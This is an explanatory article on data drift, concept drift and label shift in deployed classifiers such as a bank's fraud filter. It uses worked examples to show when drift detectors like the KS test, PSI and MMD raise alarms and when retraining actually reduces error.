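# Data drift and concept drift: deciding whether a drift alarm calls for retraining

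## What can change under a deployed classifier

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples with known answers. After deployment, the classifier usually stays fixed while the world that supplies its inputs keeps changing. These changes are called drift, and there are two main kinds. Data drift is a change in the inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers.

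Many teams run software that raises an alarm when incoming data stop resembling the training data, and some retrain the classifier at every alarm. Retraining requires labels, computing time and another round of validation, and it may be unnecessary if the inputs have changed but the classifier still gives the right answers. Whoever receives the alarm therefore has to judge what has changed and whether the change has made the classifier less accurate.

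### A fraud filter and its boundary

One example of a deployed classifier is a bank's fraud filter for card payments. For each payment, the filter receives a set of features, such as the amount and the country. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes each transaction with 30 features. The features make up the input, X. The right answer, fraud or genuine, is the label, Y. The filter turns the input into a score and flags the payment if the score passes a threshold. Banks often set two thresholds, so that they approve low-scoring payments, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to an analyst (Deng, 2026, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*), but this example needs only one.

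Picture every possible payment as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The filter flags the points in one part of this input space and passes the others, and the border between the two parts is the decision boundary. The error rate is the share of payments that the filter gets wrong. If f(x) stands for the filter's answer to input x, then

error rate = sum over all x of P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

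where P(x) is how often that input occurs and the second factor is how often the filter's answer to it is wrong.

The training algorithm drew the learned boundary from a limited sample of past payments. The best boundary is the one with the lowest possible error, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. If a missed fraud and a false alarm count equally, the best boundary runs where a payment is equally likely to be fraudulent or honest, at P(fraud | x) = 1/2. Even this boundary leaves some errors, because thieves and customers sometimes make payments that look identical.

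A change in the world can move the best decision boundary, but the learned boundary stays where it is until someone retrains the filter. The literature often blurs this distinction. For instance, Awad and Sengar (2026) write in *When Does Oversampling Help?* that a change in P(Y|X) affects the model's decision boundary, but it can affect only the boundary the model ought to have. The two boundaries can also be far apart from the start in regions where training data were sparse. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) use the term zoom-in drift for cases where the inputs later concentrate in such a region. The classifier may then perform worse because it learned only a rough approximation there, even though the best boundary has not moved.

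### Two ways to split the joint distribution

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label, for example of a large payment abroad that is also a fraud. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The first split separates how common each sort of payment is from how often that sort turns out to be fraud. The second separates how common fraud is from what frauds and genuine payments look like.

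Data drift is any change in P(X). For example, a bank that signs up thousands of students will receive more small late-night payments, whether or not fraud changes. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same kind of payment becomes more or less likely to be fraudulent. This can happen when thieves discover that an online shop does not check addresses. Covariate shift is data drift with P(Y|X) unchanged. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives seasonal shopping as an example, provided that thieves do not change their methods.

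The second split defines label shift and within-class shift. Label shift is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) unchanged. For example, fraud might double after a leak of card numbers while thieves spend as they did before. Within-class shift is a change in P(X|Y), the make-up of a single class. Microsoft's guidance page for engineers, *Understanding and adapting to data drift*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that begins to receive kittens. The ages and sizes of the cats change, but the correct label for a kitten is still "cat".

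Both splits describe the same joint distribution, so a change that looks simple in one may look complicated in the other. Suppose the filter records a single feature, whether a payment is made at home or abroad. Of 10,000 payments, 8,000 are made at home, 40 of them fraudulent, and 2,000 are made abroad, 160 of them fraudulent. The first row of the table shows this starting point, and each later row changes it in one way.

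| Situation | Payments abroad, P(X) | Frauds among all payments, P(Y) | Fraud rate at home and abroad, P(Y\|X) | Share of frauds abroad, P(X\|fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 2% | 0.5% and 8% | 80% |
| Covariate shift: customers travel more | 40% | 3.5% | 0.5% and 8% | 91% |
| Label shift: fraud doubles | 21% | 4% | 1% and 15% | 80% |
| Within-class shift: thieves move towards home | 19% | 2% | 1.2% and 5.2% | 50% |
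| Concept drift with P(X) unchanged | 20% | 2% | 1% and 6% | 60% |

During the travel season, the fraud rates for payments at home and abroad don't change, but the overall rate rises from 2% to 3.5% because a larger share of payments is made abroad, where fraud is more common. An analyst who watched only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that fraudsters had changed their behavior.

Label shift has a less obvious consequence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment x is fraudulent are

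P(fraud | x) / P(genuine | x) = [P(fraud) / P(genuine)] · [P(x | fraud) / P(x | genuine)]

Label shift multiplies the first bracket by a constant and does not change the second. Here the first bracket goes from 200 : 9,800 to 400 : 9,600, so the odds of fraud roughly double for every payment, and the fraud rate abroad rises from 8% to 15%. Strictly speaking, label shift is therefore also concept drift, except for inputs whose label was already certain. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same point. If the classes never overlap, every label is certain, and the same change can meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring that a covariate shift also change P(X|Y).

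The last row is the awkward one for anybody who monitors inputs. Forty frauds have moved from abroad to home, and forty genuine purchases have moved the other way. The mix of payments is exactly what it was, and so is the total amount of fraud, yet both fraud rates have changed. (No fraud rate in the table reaches one half, so the rule with the fewest errors is the same in every row, and a changed P(Y|X) can leave the boundary in place.)

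### Detectors, triggers and late labels

A drift detector is software that monitors a stream of data for these changes. Most detectors compare a reference window of older data with a current window of recent data, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large to be due to chance. Some use only the inputs or the classifier's scores, and others count its mistakes.

A retraining trigger is the rule that determines when an alarm leads to a new model. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe a general procedure for detectors that monitor a classifier's performance. Once the drift measure passes its threshold, the program immediately trains the classifier on recent data with their true labels. Many companies don't use a detector and instead replace the whole model at fixed intervals, which Microsoft calls the most typical practice in industry. Prati and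 de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that a monitoring method may trigger unnecessary adaptation if it cannot distinguish a worse decision boundary from a passing shift, such as a change in how common fraud is. In budget terms, retraining is unnecessary when it lowers the error on current data by too little to repay its cost.

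The obvious way to check an alarm is to count the classifier's recent mistakes, but this requires true labels, which tend to arrive late. Awad and Sengar define label delay as the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label, and note that clinical labels have to wait for follow-up and fraud labels for disputes. Nguyen and colleagues measured the delay in a working fraud system as the time from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of that card. Only 1% of the fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. The delay arises because investigators have to confirm each case and their time is limited. Other frauds raise no suspicion and are discovered weeks later, when a cardholder complains.

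Card issuers limit how long a customer has to demand a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed payment, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that this limits how late the labels for some payments can arrive. Other labels never arrive. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and Prati and de Faria count credit and medical screening among the fields where the model's decisions keep some true outcomes from being observed. Deng makes the same point about fraud operations. The labels that arrive are therefore old and come from a selected sample, so an error rate computed from them can mislead.

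This explains the appeal of detectors that need no labels, but it also limits them. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, concept drift can be detected before labels arrive only if P(X) happens to change along with P(Y|X).

### Where the terms come from, and where they clash

The phrase "concept drift" goes back at least to Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), where it means that concepts change over time. Their example was a barometer, whose low readings are noisy because rain follows them only sometimes. Drift occurs if signs that used to predict rain well predict it badly for months, as may happen after a volcanic eruption. They built a program, STAGGER, to distinguish drift from noise.

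Widmer and Kubat's 1993 paper *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* divided drift into real and virtual. Real drift is a change in the world, such as people changing their minds about what counts as modern music. Virtual drift happens only in the computer's model of the world, for instance because the features leave out something relevant or because the training examples came in a skewed order. This original definition of virtual drift did not include a formula.

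The formulas in use today owe much to *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), which appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2014. The survey defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution and real drift as a change in P(Y|X). It also lists existing meanings of "virtual drift", including a change in the data that moves the decision boundary and a change that leaves the target concept alone. The survey uses the term inconsistently itself, first defining virtual drift as a change in P(X) that does not affect P(Y|X), then a few lines later applying the term to a change in P(X) without requiring that P(Y|X) stay the same.

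Later authors still disagree on what "virtual drift" means. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use the term for any change in P(X), as does *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Awad and Sengar use it only for changes that leave P(Y|X) the same. Cossu and colleagues use it for exposure to new or formerly sparse regions of the input space, provided that all earlier inputs keep their labels. The meaning of "concept drift" also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, including a change in P(X) alone.

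In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) criticized this inconsistency and sensibly proposed using one name for any change in P(X) and adding the prefix "pure" when P(Y|X) stays the same. The proposal was not adopted widely enough to end the confusion, which also affects the examples people use. Khan and Sadaoui illustrate real drift with customers' holiday spending and virtual drift with fraudsters' new tactics, but by their own definitions the two examples seem to be swapped.

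The class boundary can move while the input distribution, P(X), stays the same. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader of property news who buys a home and then starts looking for a holiday let. The same articles keep arriving in the same proportions, but those about houses are now irrelevant and those about holiday homes are relevant. Microsoft's guidance wrongly asserts that "model drift does not occur if there is no data drift", although it defines data drift as a change in the input distribution and model drift as a change in the class boundary, and these definitions don't imply that one requires the other. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) defines concept drift, for its purposes, as exactly the case where the boundary moves and P(X) doesn't. It also suggests that the mistaken belief may come from methods advertised as concept drift detectors, many of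 which monitor only P(X) on the assumption that the two changes occur together. A team that treats this assumption as always true will take the absence of an alarm as proof that the classifier still works well.

Microsoft's page also says that both kinds of drift require adaptation. Gama and colleagues again disagree, and say that only changes that affect the predictive decision require it. Their position is better because it bases the need for adaptation on whether the drift affects the classifier's decisions.

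From here on, data drift means any change in P(X), and concept drift means only a change in P(Y|X). Covariate shift, used here instead of "virtual drift", means a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. None of these terms implies that the classifier has become worse. A harmful shift is any shift that raises the deployed classifier's error beyond a tolerance its owner has stated.

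## When a change in the inputs leaves the decision boundary valid

A deployed classifier makes mistakes for two reasons. Some inputs are ambiguous, and even the best boundary puts a share of them on the wrong side. Other mistakes arise because the learned boundary and the best boundary lie in different places, so that the classifier gives the less likely answer to every input between them. With two classes, called "lower" and "upper" here, the error rate is the sum of both parts:

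error rate = lowest possible error + sum over all x where the two boundaries disagree of P(x) · |2 · P(upper | x) − 1|

The absolute-value factor is 0 when both classes are equally likely at x and 1 when the label is certain. Retraining can remove only the second part of the error. A change in the inputs may increase either part, or neither.

### Two normal classes and a boundary at 0

Take a single feature x and two equally common classes. Inputs of the lower class follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and inputs of the upper class follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The log-odds are the logarithm of P(upper | x) / P(lower | x), which is positive wherever the upper class is more likely. For these two bell curves

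log-odds = [(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x

The log-odds are zero at x = 0, so the best boundary is 0. Suppose the learned boundary is there too. The classifier misclassifies an upper-class input if it falls more than two standard deviations below the class mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. The same holds for the lower class by symmetry, so the overall error rate is 2.3%.

In case 1, the classes move apart, to means of −3 and 3. The log-odds are now 6x, so P(Y|X) has changed at every input except 0. At x = 0.5, for example, the probability of the upper class rises from 88% to 95%. This is concept drift by definition, and also data drift, because the variance of the inputs doubles from 5 to 10. Yet the best boundary is still 0, and the error falls from 2.3% to 0.13%. An input detector would probably raise an alarm, but retraining would at best reproduce the same boundary.

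A change in P(Y|X) therefore doesn't always change the decision boundary. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, describe the case where the boundary stays the same because, at every input, the old and new probabilities of a class are on the same side of one half. Their example is crowdsourcing, where amateurs label pictures less reliably than experts do. As long as the amateurs are right more often than wrong, both groups' labels imply the same best classifier, and the amateurs' labels remain useful for training. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, model cases where the best boundary does move, for instance by a shift or a rotation.

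The change in P(Y|X) still matters to anyone who uses the scores as probabilities. Suppose a bank automatically blocks a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 95%. With log-odds of 4x, this cutoff is at x = 0.74, but after the classes move apart it should be at 0.49. If the bank kept the old cutoff, payments between the two values would go to an analyst unnecessarily. The change also matters when a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, because the boundary that minimizes cost is then at a probability other than one half.

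Scores can go wrong in this way while their order stays nearly intact. The usual measure of order is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tracks a model of severe tooth loss trained on 2016 survey data. By 2024, the model's AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ratio of observed to predicted cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, so it was predicting about a quarter more cases than were observed.

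In case 2, the log-odds stay at 4x, but the inputs now follow a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This is pure covariate shift. The classes overlap most between −1 and 1, a range that contained only 16% of the old inputs but contains 95% of the new ones. At x = 0.25, the upper class has a probability of 73%, so even the best classifier misclassifies about 27% of inputs there. Its average error over all the new inputs is about 22%.

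The error has risen almost tenfold, and retraining cannot lower it because the best boundary is still 0. More labels of the same kind would not make the inputs less ambiguous. A new feature that separates the classes or a rule that sends inputs near 0 to a person might help.

In case 3, every input between 0 and 2 now belongs to the lower class, but the distribution of the inputs does not change, so a detector that compares only inputs cannot detect the change. A quarter of all inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the classifier gets them all wrong. Together with the mistakes it already made below 0, this brings its error to about 26%. A boundary at 2 would reduce the error to 1.1%, so retraining would help a great deal.

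Between these extremes, the best boundary may move so little that the old one remains good enough. If both classes shift to the right by 0.2, the best boundary moves to 0.2, but the old boundary's error rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%. A shift of 1 raises it to 8%. A small shift adds little error because few inputs lie between the old and new boundaries, and those that do are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

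Correcting such a small displacement can even do harm. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, use the same model of two normal classes, with means ±μ and standard deviation σ. They compare keeping the old boundary with moving it to the average of n new, unlabelled inputs. The average follows the shift but has sampling error, so moving the boundary helps only if the shift exceeds a critical size. For large n, this size is close to √(μ² + σ²) / √n. In the present example, it is about 0.22 with 100 inputs.

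### Where retraining helps although the rule has not changed

In Case 2 the learned boundary happened to coincide with the best one. Suppose instead that training on a small sample had placed the learned boundary at 0.2. On the original inputs this mistake adds 0.2 percentage points of error, which nobody is likely to notice. Once the inputs are concentrated around 0, the same mistake adds 3 points, raising the error from the unavoidable 22% to about 25%. Retraining on labelled inputs from near 0 can remove the extra 3 points.

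Cossu and colleagues call this zoom-in drift. They call a second form expansionary drift, in which the inputs enter a region that the training data never covered. If a batch of inputs now arrived around x = 10, the classifier would assign all of them to the upper class because it learned that everything above 0 belongs there. Those predictions might be right, but the training data contained no evidence either way.

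Inputs from regions the training data did not cover can expose a badly learned boundary even though the true boundary has not moved (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021, *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*). Strictly speaking, it is meaningless to ask whether P(Y|X) has changed in such a region, because the comparison applies only to inputs that can occur both before and after the drift (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023, *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*).

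The type of drift also determines what to do with the old training data. After zoom-in or expansionary drift, the old labels are still correct, and Oliveira and colleagues warn that training a new model from scratch wastes what the old one learned. After Case 3, the old labels between 0 and 2 are wrong and should be discarded.

An experiment by Cossu and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They trained a small neural network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, giving it one pair of digits at a time, so each new pair was an expansionary drift. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for guessing. When they trained the network only on the latest pair, it largely forgot the earlier ones, and its average kappa over all pairs seen so far was 0.46. When they also trained it on a store of 500 older images,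 the average was 0.94.

In a second version, all the digits were present from the start but the question changed, for example from "is it even?" to "is it greater than 4?". The stored images still had labels for the old question, which conflicted with the new answers, and using them made the new task harder to learn. A team that retrains without knowing which kind of drift it faces may therefore keep or discard the wrong data.

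### Label shift and the position of the threshold

Label shift does move the best boundary, but in a way that often needs no retraining. Suppose the upper class shrinks from half of all inputs to a tenth, while each class keeps its own distribution. The log-odds fall by the same amount everywhere, from 4x to 4x − 2.2, because log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2. The best boundary is now 0.55. Jhawar and Wang give the general formula, in which π is the new share of the upper class:

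best boundary = σ² / (2μ) · log[(1 − π) / π]

The old boundary gets 2.3% of each class wrong, so its overall error stays at 2.3% whatever the mix of classes. Moving the boundary to 0.55 reduces the error to 1.2%. A team that watched only the error rate would see no change, although almost half of the mistakes had become avoidable.

To move the threshold, the team needs the new class shares, which it can estimate without new labels if it assumes label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two main approaches. One uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true class. In the example, the classifier answers "upper" for 97.7% of upper-class inputs and 2.3% of lower-class ones. If it now answers "upper" 11.8% of the time, the upper class must make up (11.8 − 2.3) / (97.7 − 2.3), or 10%, of the inputs.

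The other approach, expectation-maximization, starts with a guess at the shares, adjusts every predicted probability to fit the guess, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. It relies on accurate probabilities from the classifier. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports simulations in which the estimates got worse as the probabilities became less accurate, but stayed much closer to the truth than with no correction.

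Both approaches fail if the assumption is wrong, and a summary of the inputs may not reveal that it is. After the upper class shrinks to a tenth, the average input is −1.6 and the best boundary has moved to the right. A team that mistook this for a leftward shift of both classes might move the boundary to −1.6, which would raise the error from 2.3% to 31%. If both classes had really shifted by −1.6, the same correction would have reduced the error from 17% to 2.3%. Jhawar and Wang prove more generally that two populations with the same average can call for opposite actions. Richer statistics than the average may separate such populations, because their full distributions differ.

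A team with some new labels can correct the log-odds by a constant without deciding whether label shift is the cause. This corrects what *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls level drift, in which predicted risks are too high or too low overall but the relative weights of the features still hold. Structural drift, in which the weights change, requires a new model. In the paper's data from Silesian intensive-care units, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between periods, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out. Changes in how individual features relate to the outcome are therefore weak evidence that the model needs replacing.

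Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, compared the two remedies. Their score used 14 answers from a 2015 survey of American high-school students to estimate whether a student had attempted suicide in the past year. Applied unchanged to four later surveys, up to 2023, it ranked students as well as before, with an AUC between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. When only 250 new labels were available, changing the constant gave better results than refitting the whole model in all 50 repetitions for every survey. The refitted models also ranked students worse than the unchanged score did. Changing the constant worked even though label shift alone does not explain this drift. In three of the four surveys, students' answers had changed in a way that pointed to more attempts,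 while attempts had become less common among students who gave the same answers. Under pure label shift, both changes would have pushed the average risk in the same direction.

### When drift forces a new model: the theory of Hinder and co-authors

The examples so far rely on knowing the distributions. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, ask more generally when drift makes a new model necessary. Their answer depends on the hypothesis class, the set of all models that a learning method can produce, and on the loss, the measure of how bad a prediction is. They compare two time windows and define four kinds of model drift:

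- Strong model drift: no single model in the class comes close to the lowest possible loss in both windows.
- Weak model drift: at least one model that was optimal in the first window is no longer optimal in the second.
- Algorithmic model drift: with high probability, training on the second window produces a clearly better model for that window than training on the first.
- Loss-based model drift: a model that was optimal in the first window has a higher loss in the second.

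If the loss counts mistakes, Case 3 satisfies all four definitions. Case 2 satisfies only the last definition, because the loss rises while the boundary at 0 remains optimal. Under the label shift in the example, the old boundary stops being optimal but its loss stays the same.

Strong and weak drift differ in whether luck in training matters. Hinder and colleagues give an example equivalent to this one. The inputs 1 and 2 arrive with labels 0 and 1, and the model class contains two rules that both classify them perfectly. One rule answers 1 when the input is at least 2, and the other answers 1 only when it is exactly 2. Later the input 3 also arrives, with label 1, and only the first rule is still correct. Whether the team needs a new model depends on which of the two equally good rules training happened to produce. If the loss singles out one optimal model, training luck cannot make this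 difference, and strong and weak drift coincide.

Theorem 1 states that strong model drift occurs if and only if there is concept drift, meaning a change in P(Y|X). The theorem assumes two classes, models that output a probability, and a hypothesis class flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. It also assumes that the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, coded as 0 or 1.

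The proof rests on splitting the expected loss of a model h into two terms:

expected loss = average of [h(X) − P(Y=1|X)]² + average of P(Y=1|X) · [1 − P(Y=1|X)]

The second term is noise that no model can remove. A sufficiently flexible model class can bring the first term arbitrarily close to zero by matching P(Y=1|X). If P(Y=1|X) is the same in both windows, the same function is optimal in both, however much the inputs have changed, but if it differs, no single function can match it in both.

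Case 1 counts as model drift under this theorem, although the best boundary stays at 0. This is consistent because the theorem is about errors in the predicted probabilities, while the error rate is the share of wrong answers. The definition also has no minimum loss, and keeping the old probabilities in Case 1 adds only about 0.00006 to the mean squared error, because few inputs remain near 0, where the old and new probabilities differ. For a team that cares about wrong answers, the theorem is not a reason to retrain whenever P(Y|X) changes.

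According to Corollary 1, covariate shift cannot cause strong model drift for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, or for decision trees, which split the input space step by step. The same holds for radial-basis-function networks. Covariate shift can cause strong model drift for support vector machines, which separate the classes by the widest possible gap, and for linear regression. Hinder and colleagues conclude that users of the first group can keep their old training data after a covariate shift, while users of the second group may have to discard it.

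The proof for the second group uses two features, x₁ and x₂, and labels an input positive when they have the same sign. In the first window, every input has a negative x₁, so those labelled positive lie below the line x₂ = 0. In the second window, every input has a positive x₁, so those labelled positive lie above it. The labelling rule is the same in both windows, and the line separates the classes perfectly in each. But the positive side has switched, so a linear model that learned this boundary from the first window misclassifies every input in the second.

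A decision tree trained on the first window would do just as badly on the second, since nothing in its data suggested a split on x₁. The corollary guarantees only that one tree can fit both windows, and the old tree need not be that one. After expansionary drift, the owner of a tree still has to collect labels from the new region. The advantage is that the tree can learn them without giving up what it knew, whereas a straight line has to abandon one region to fit the other. (The proof concerns linear support vector machines. With a suitable kernel, a function that lets them draw curved boundaries, they can fit both windows too, and a tree limited to a single split cannot.)

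According to the paper's Theorem 3, the model's loss rises exactly when retraining would help, provided that the lowest possible loss is the same in both windows and the training method finds the optimum given enough data. Without the condition on the lowest possible loss, the rule of retraining when the error rises can fail in both directions. In Case 2 the error rises but retraining is useless, and under label shift the error stays level although a better boundary exists. Even true labels therefore do not show whether retraining would help unless one also knows how well the best classifier could do.

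### Why the model's flexibility matters

When a model is too simple to represent the true relation, its best fit depends on where the inputs lie. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the model can fit only straight lines. The best line has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. If the inputs move from the first range to the second, the old line fits poorly even though the relation is the same. A model that can fit parabolas would have learned y = x² from the first range, so it would stay accurate wherever the inputs moved.

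A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the true function. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that simple parametric models need a correction for covariate shift when they are misspecified, according to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023), which extends the result to flexible models. The correction, importance weighting, retrains the model on the old labelled data, weighting each example by the new density of its input divided by the old density. It needs no new labels, but it works only where the old data cover the new inputs. It cannot help in the example with the two signs because the old and new inputs do not overlap.

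If the class contains the true function, the correction is unnecessary and can be wasteful. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary training on the old data alone finds the optimal predictor for the new inputs and needs fewer examples than the weighted version. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that very large models, such as modern neural networks, tend to cope better with covariate shift because their capacity brings them close to containing the true function. This protection is incomplete, since a class of smooth functions cannot contain one that jumps. A flexible model can also learn the wrong boundary in a region where training data is sparse, even if it could represent the right one.

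When the model class is limited, concept drift can also leave the best model unchanged. Suppose a small pocket of upper-class inputs sits around −3, well inside the region where most inputs belong to the lower class, and later moves to −4. The move changes P(Y|X) in both places. The best single-threshold classifier misclassifies the pocket both before and after the move, so its threshold and error stay the same.

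*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* proves that such mismatches exist for every model class of limited complexity, as measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. On any set of more than 4(d + 1) points, one can construct a concept drift that leaves the best model and its loss unchanged. If the class is not too small for its dimension, one can also find a set of at most d + 1 points on which a covariate shift alone changes the best model. One therefore cannot, in general, infer from the type of drift whether a new model is needed, although these existence proofs do not show how often such drifts occur in practice.

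### The cases side by side

The table gives the error of the old boundary on the new data and the lowest error that any model of the same kind could reach. Retraining or a new threshold can reduce the error by at most the difference between the two.

| Change | Best boundary | Error with the old boundary | Lowest possible error | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: classes move apart | Stays at 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% | Keep the boundary; correct the scores if they serve as probabilities |
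| Case 2: inputs gather round 0 | Stays at 0 | 22% | 22% | Better features or human review; retraining gains nothing |
| Case 3: inputs between 0 and 2 change class | Moves to 2 | 26% | 1.1% | Retrain on new labels and drop the old ones that contradict them |
| Both classes shift by 0.2 | Moves to 0.2 | 2.5% | 2.3% | Usually nothing |
| Zoom-in drift, with the learned boundary at 0.2 | Stays at 0 | 25% | 22% | Label inputs in the crowded region; retrain on old and new data |
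| Expansionary drift | Unchanged where data existed | Unknown without labels | Unknown without labels | Label inputs from the new region and add them to the old data |
| Label shift: upper class falls to 10% | Moves to 0.55 | 2.3% | 1.2% | Estimate the new class shares and move the threshold |
| Covariate shift with a straight-line model (the two-sign example) | Same line, answers swapped | 100% | 0% | Refit on recent data, or train a more flexible model on both windows |

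## What distribution-only detectors measure, and why they raise needless alarms

The errors in the table above depend on labels as well as inputs. A distribution-only detector has no labels for current data, so it compares only the inputs or the classifier's scores for them. Common detectors differ mainly in how they summarize each window and how they measure the distance between the summaries.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

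The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every value z, the program computes the share of the reference window at or below z, F_ref(z), and the same share for the current window, F_cur(z). The KS distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

The distance D is 0 if the two windows have the same distribution of values and 1 if their ranges do not overlap. Two samples from the same source always differ a little. If each contains n inputs, D exceeds 1.36 · √(2/n) about 5% of the time, so a team that accepts this rate of false alarms uses that value as its threshold. For two windows of 1,000 inputs, the threshold is 0.061.

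In Case 1 of the example with two normal classes, the class means move from ±2 to ±3. The old and new cumulative distributions differ most at −2.5 and 2.5. The share of inputs below −2.5 rises from 15.4% to 34.6%, so D is 0.19, three times the threshold. An alarm is almost certain, although the classifier's error has fallen from 2.3% to 0.13%.

With many features, the program tests each one separately and has to combine the results. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares shift detectors on images, uses the Bonferroni correction. With K tests, the program raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K.

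Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features relate to one another. Suppose half of a bank's payments are large and come from abroad, while the other half are small and domestic. If the foreign payments become small and the domestic ones large, with the same two sizes as before, the distributions of origin and size don't change, so the KS distance is 0 for both. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study of drift tests at the online retailer Trendyol, therefore recommends adding tests that compare all the features jointly.

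### The population stability index

Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as the most widely used measure of its kind. The program sorts a feature or a score into bins. If q_j is the share of the reference window in bin j and p_j the share of the current window, then

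PSI = sum over all bins of (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j)

Both factors have the same sign, so every bin that has gained or lost inputs adds to the total. Unlike the KS test, the index also works for categories without a natural order, such as the channel a customer used to apply for a loan. It becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one window but not the other, and programs commonly avoid this by replacing the zero with a small number.

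In Case 1, with cuts at −2.5, 0 and 2.5, the two outer bins each grow from 15.4% to 34.6% of the inputs, and the two inner bins each shrink from 34.6% to 15.4%. Each bin contributes 0.154 to the PSI, for a total of about 0.62.

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and a higher one may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these limits to a 1994 book by Lewis and point out that they are not based on a tolerable size of shift or on sampling noise. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. The PSI in Case 1 is far above both upper limits, so a bank that followed the custom might rebuild a model that had just become more accurate.

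### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs instead of single features. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. Rabanser and colleagues use

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / σ)

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared discrepancy combines three averages:

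MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the current window − 2 · average k between the windows

If both windows come from the same distribution, pairs from different windows are on average as similar as pairs from the same window, and MMD² is close to 0. In Case 1, with σ = 4, the average similarity is 0.40 and 0.36 within the two windows and 0.33 between them, so MMD² is about 0.10.

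This figure has no fixed scale, so the program finds the threshold with a permutation test. It pools the two windows, splits the pool at random into two new windows, recomputes MMD², and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a result at least as large as the original. The method is slow because it compares every pair of inputs. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, which made the test practical for a table of 137.5 million rows.

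### A classifier that tells old inputs from new

The last common method turns drift detection into a classification problem. It labels every input in the reference window "old" and every input in the current window "new", ignoring the real labels. It then trains a second classifier on half of the data to predict these labels and tests it on the other half. If the second classifier does better than guessing, the windows differ. Researchers call this classifier a domain classifier or a virtual classifier, and the procedure is also known as adversarial validation. One well-known version, D3, slides its windows along the stream and measures the classifier's performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

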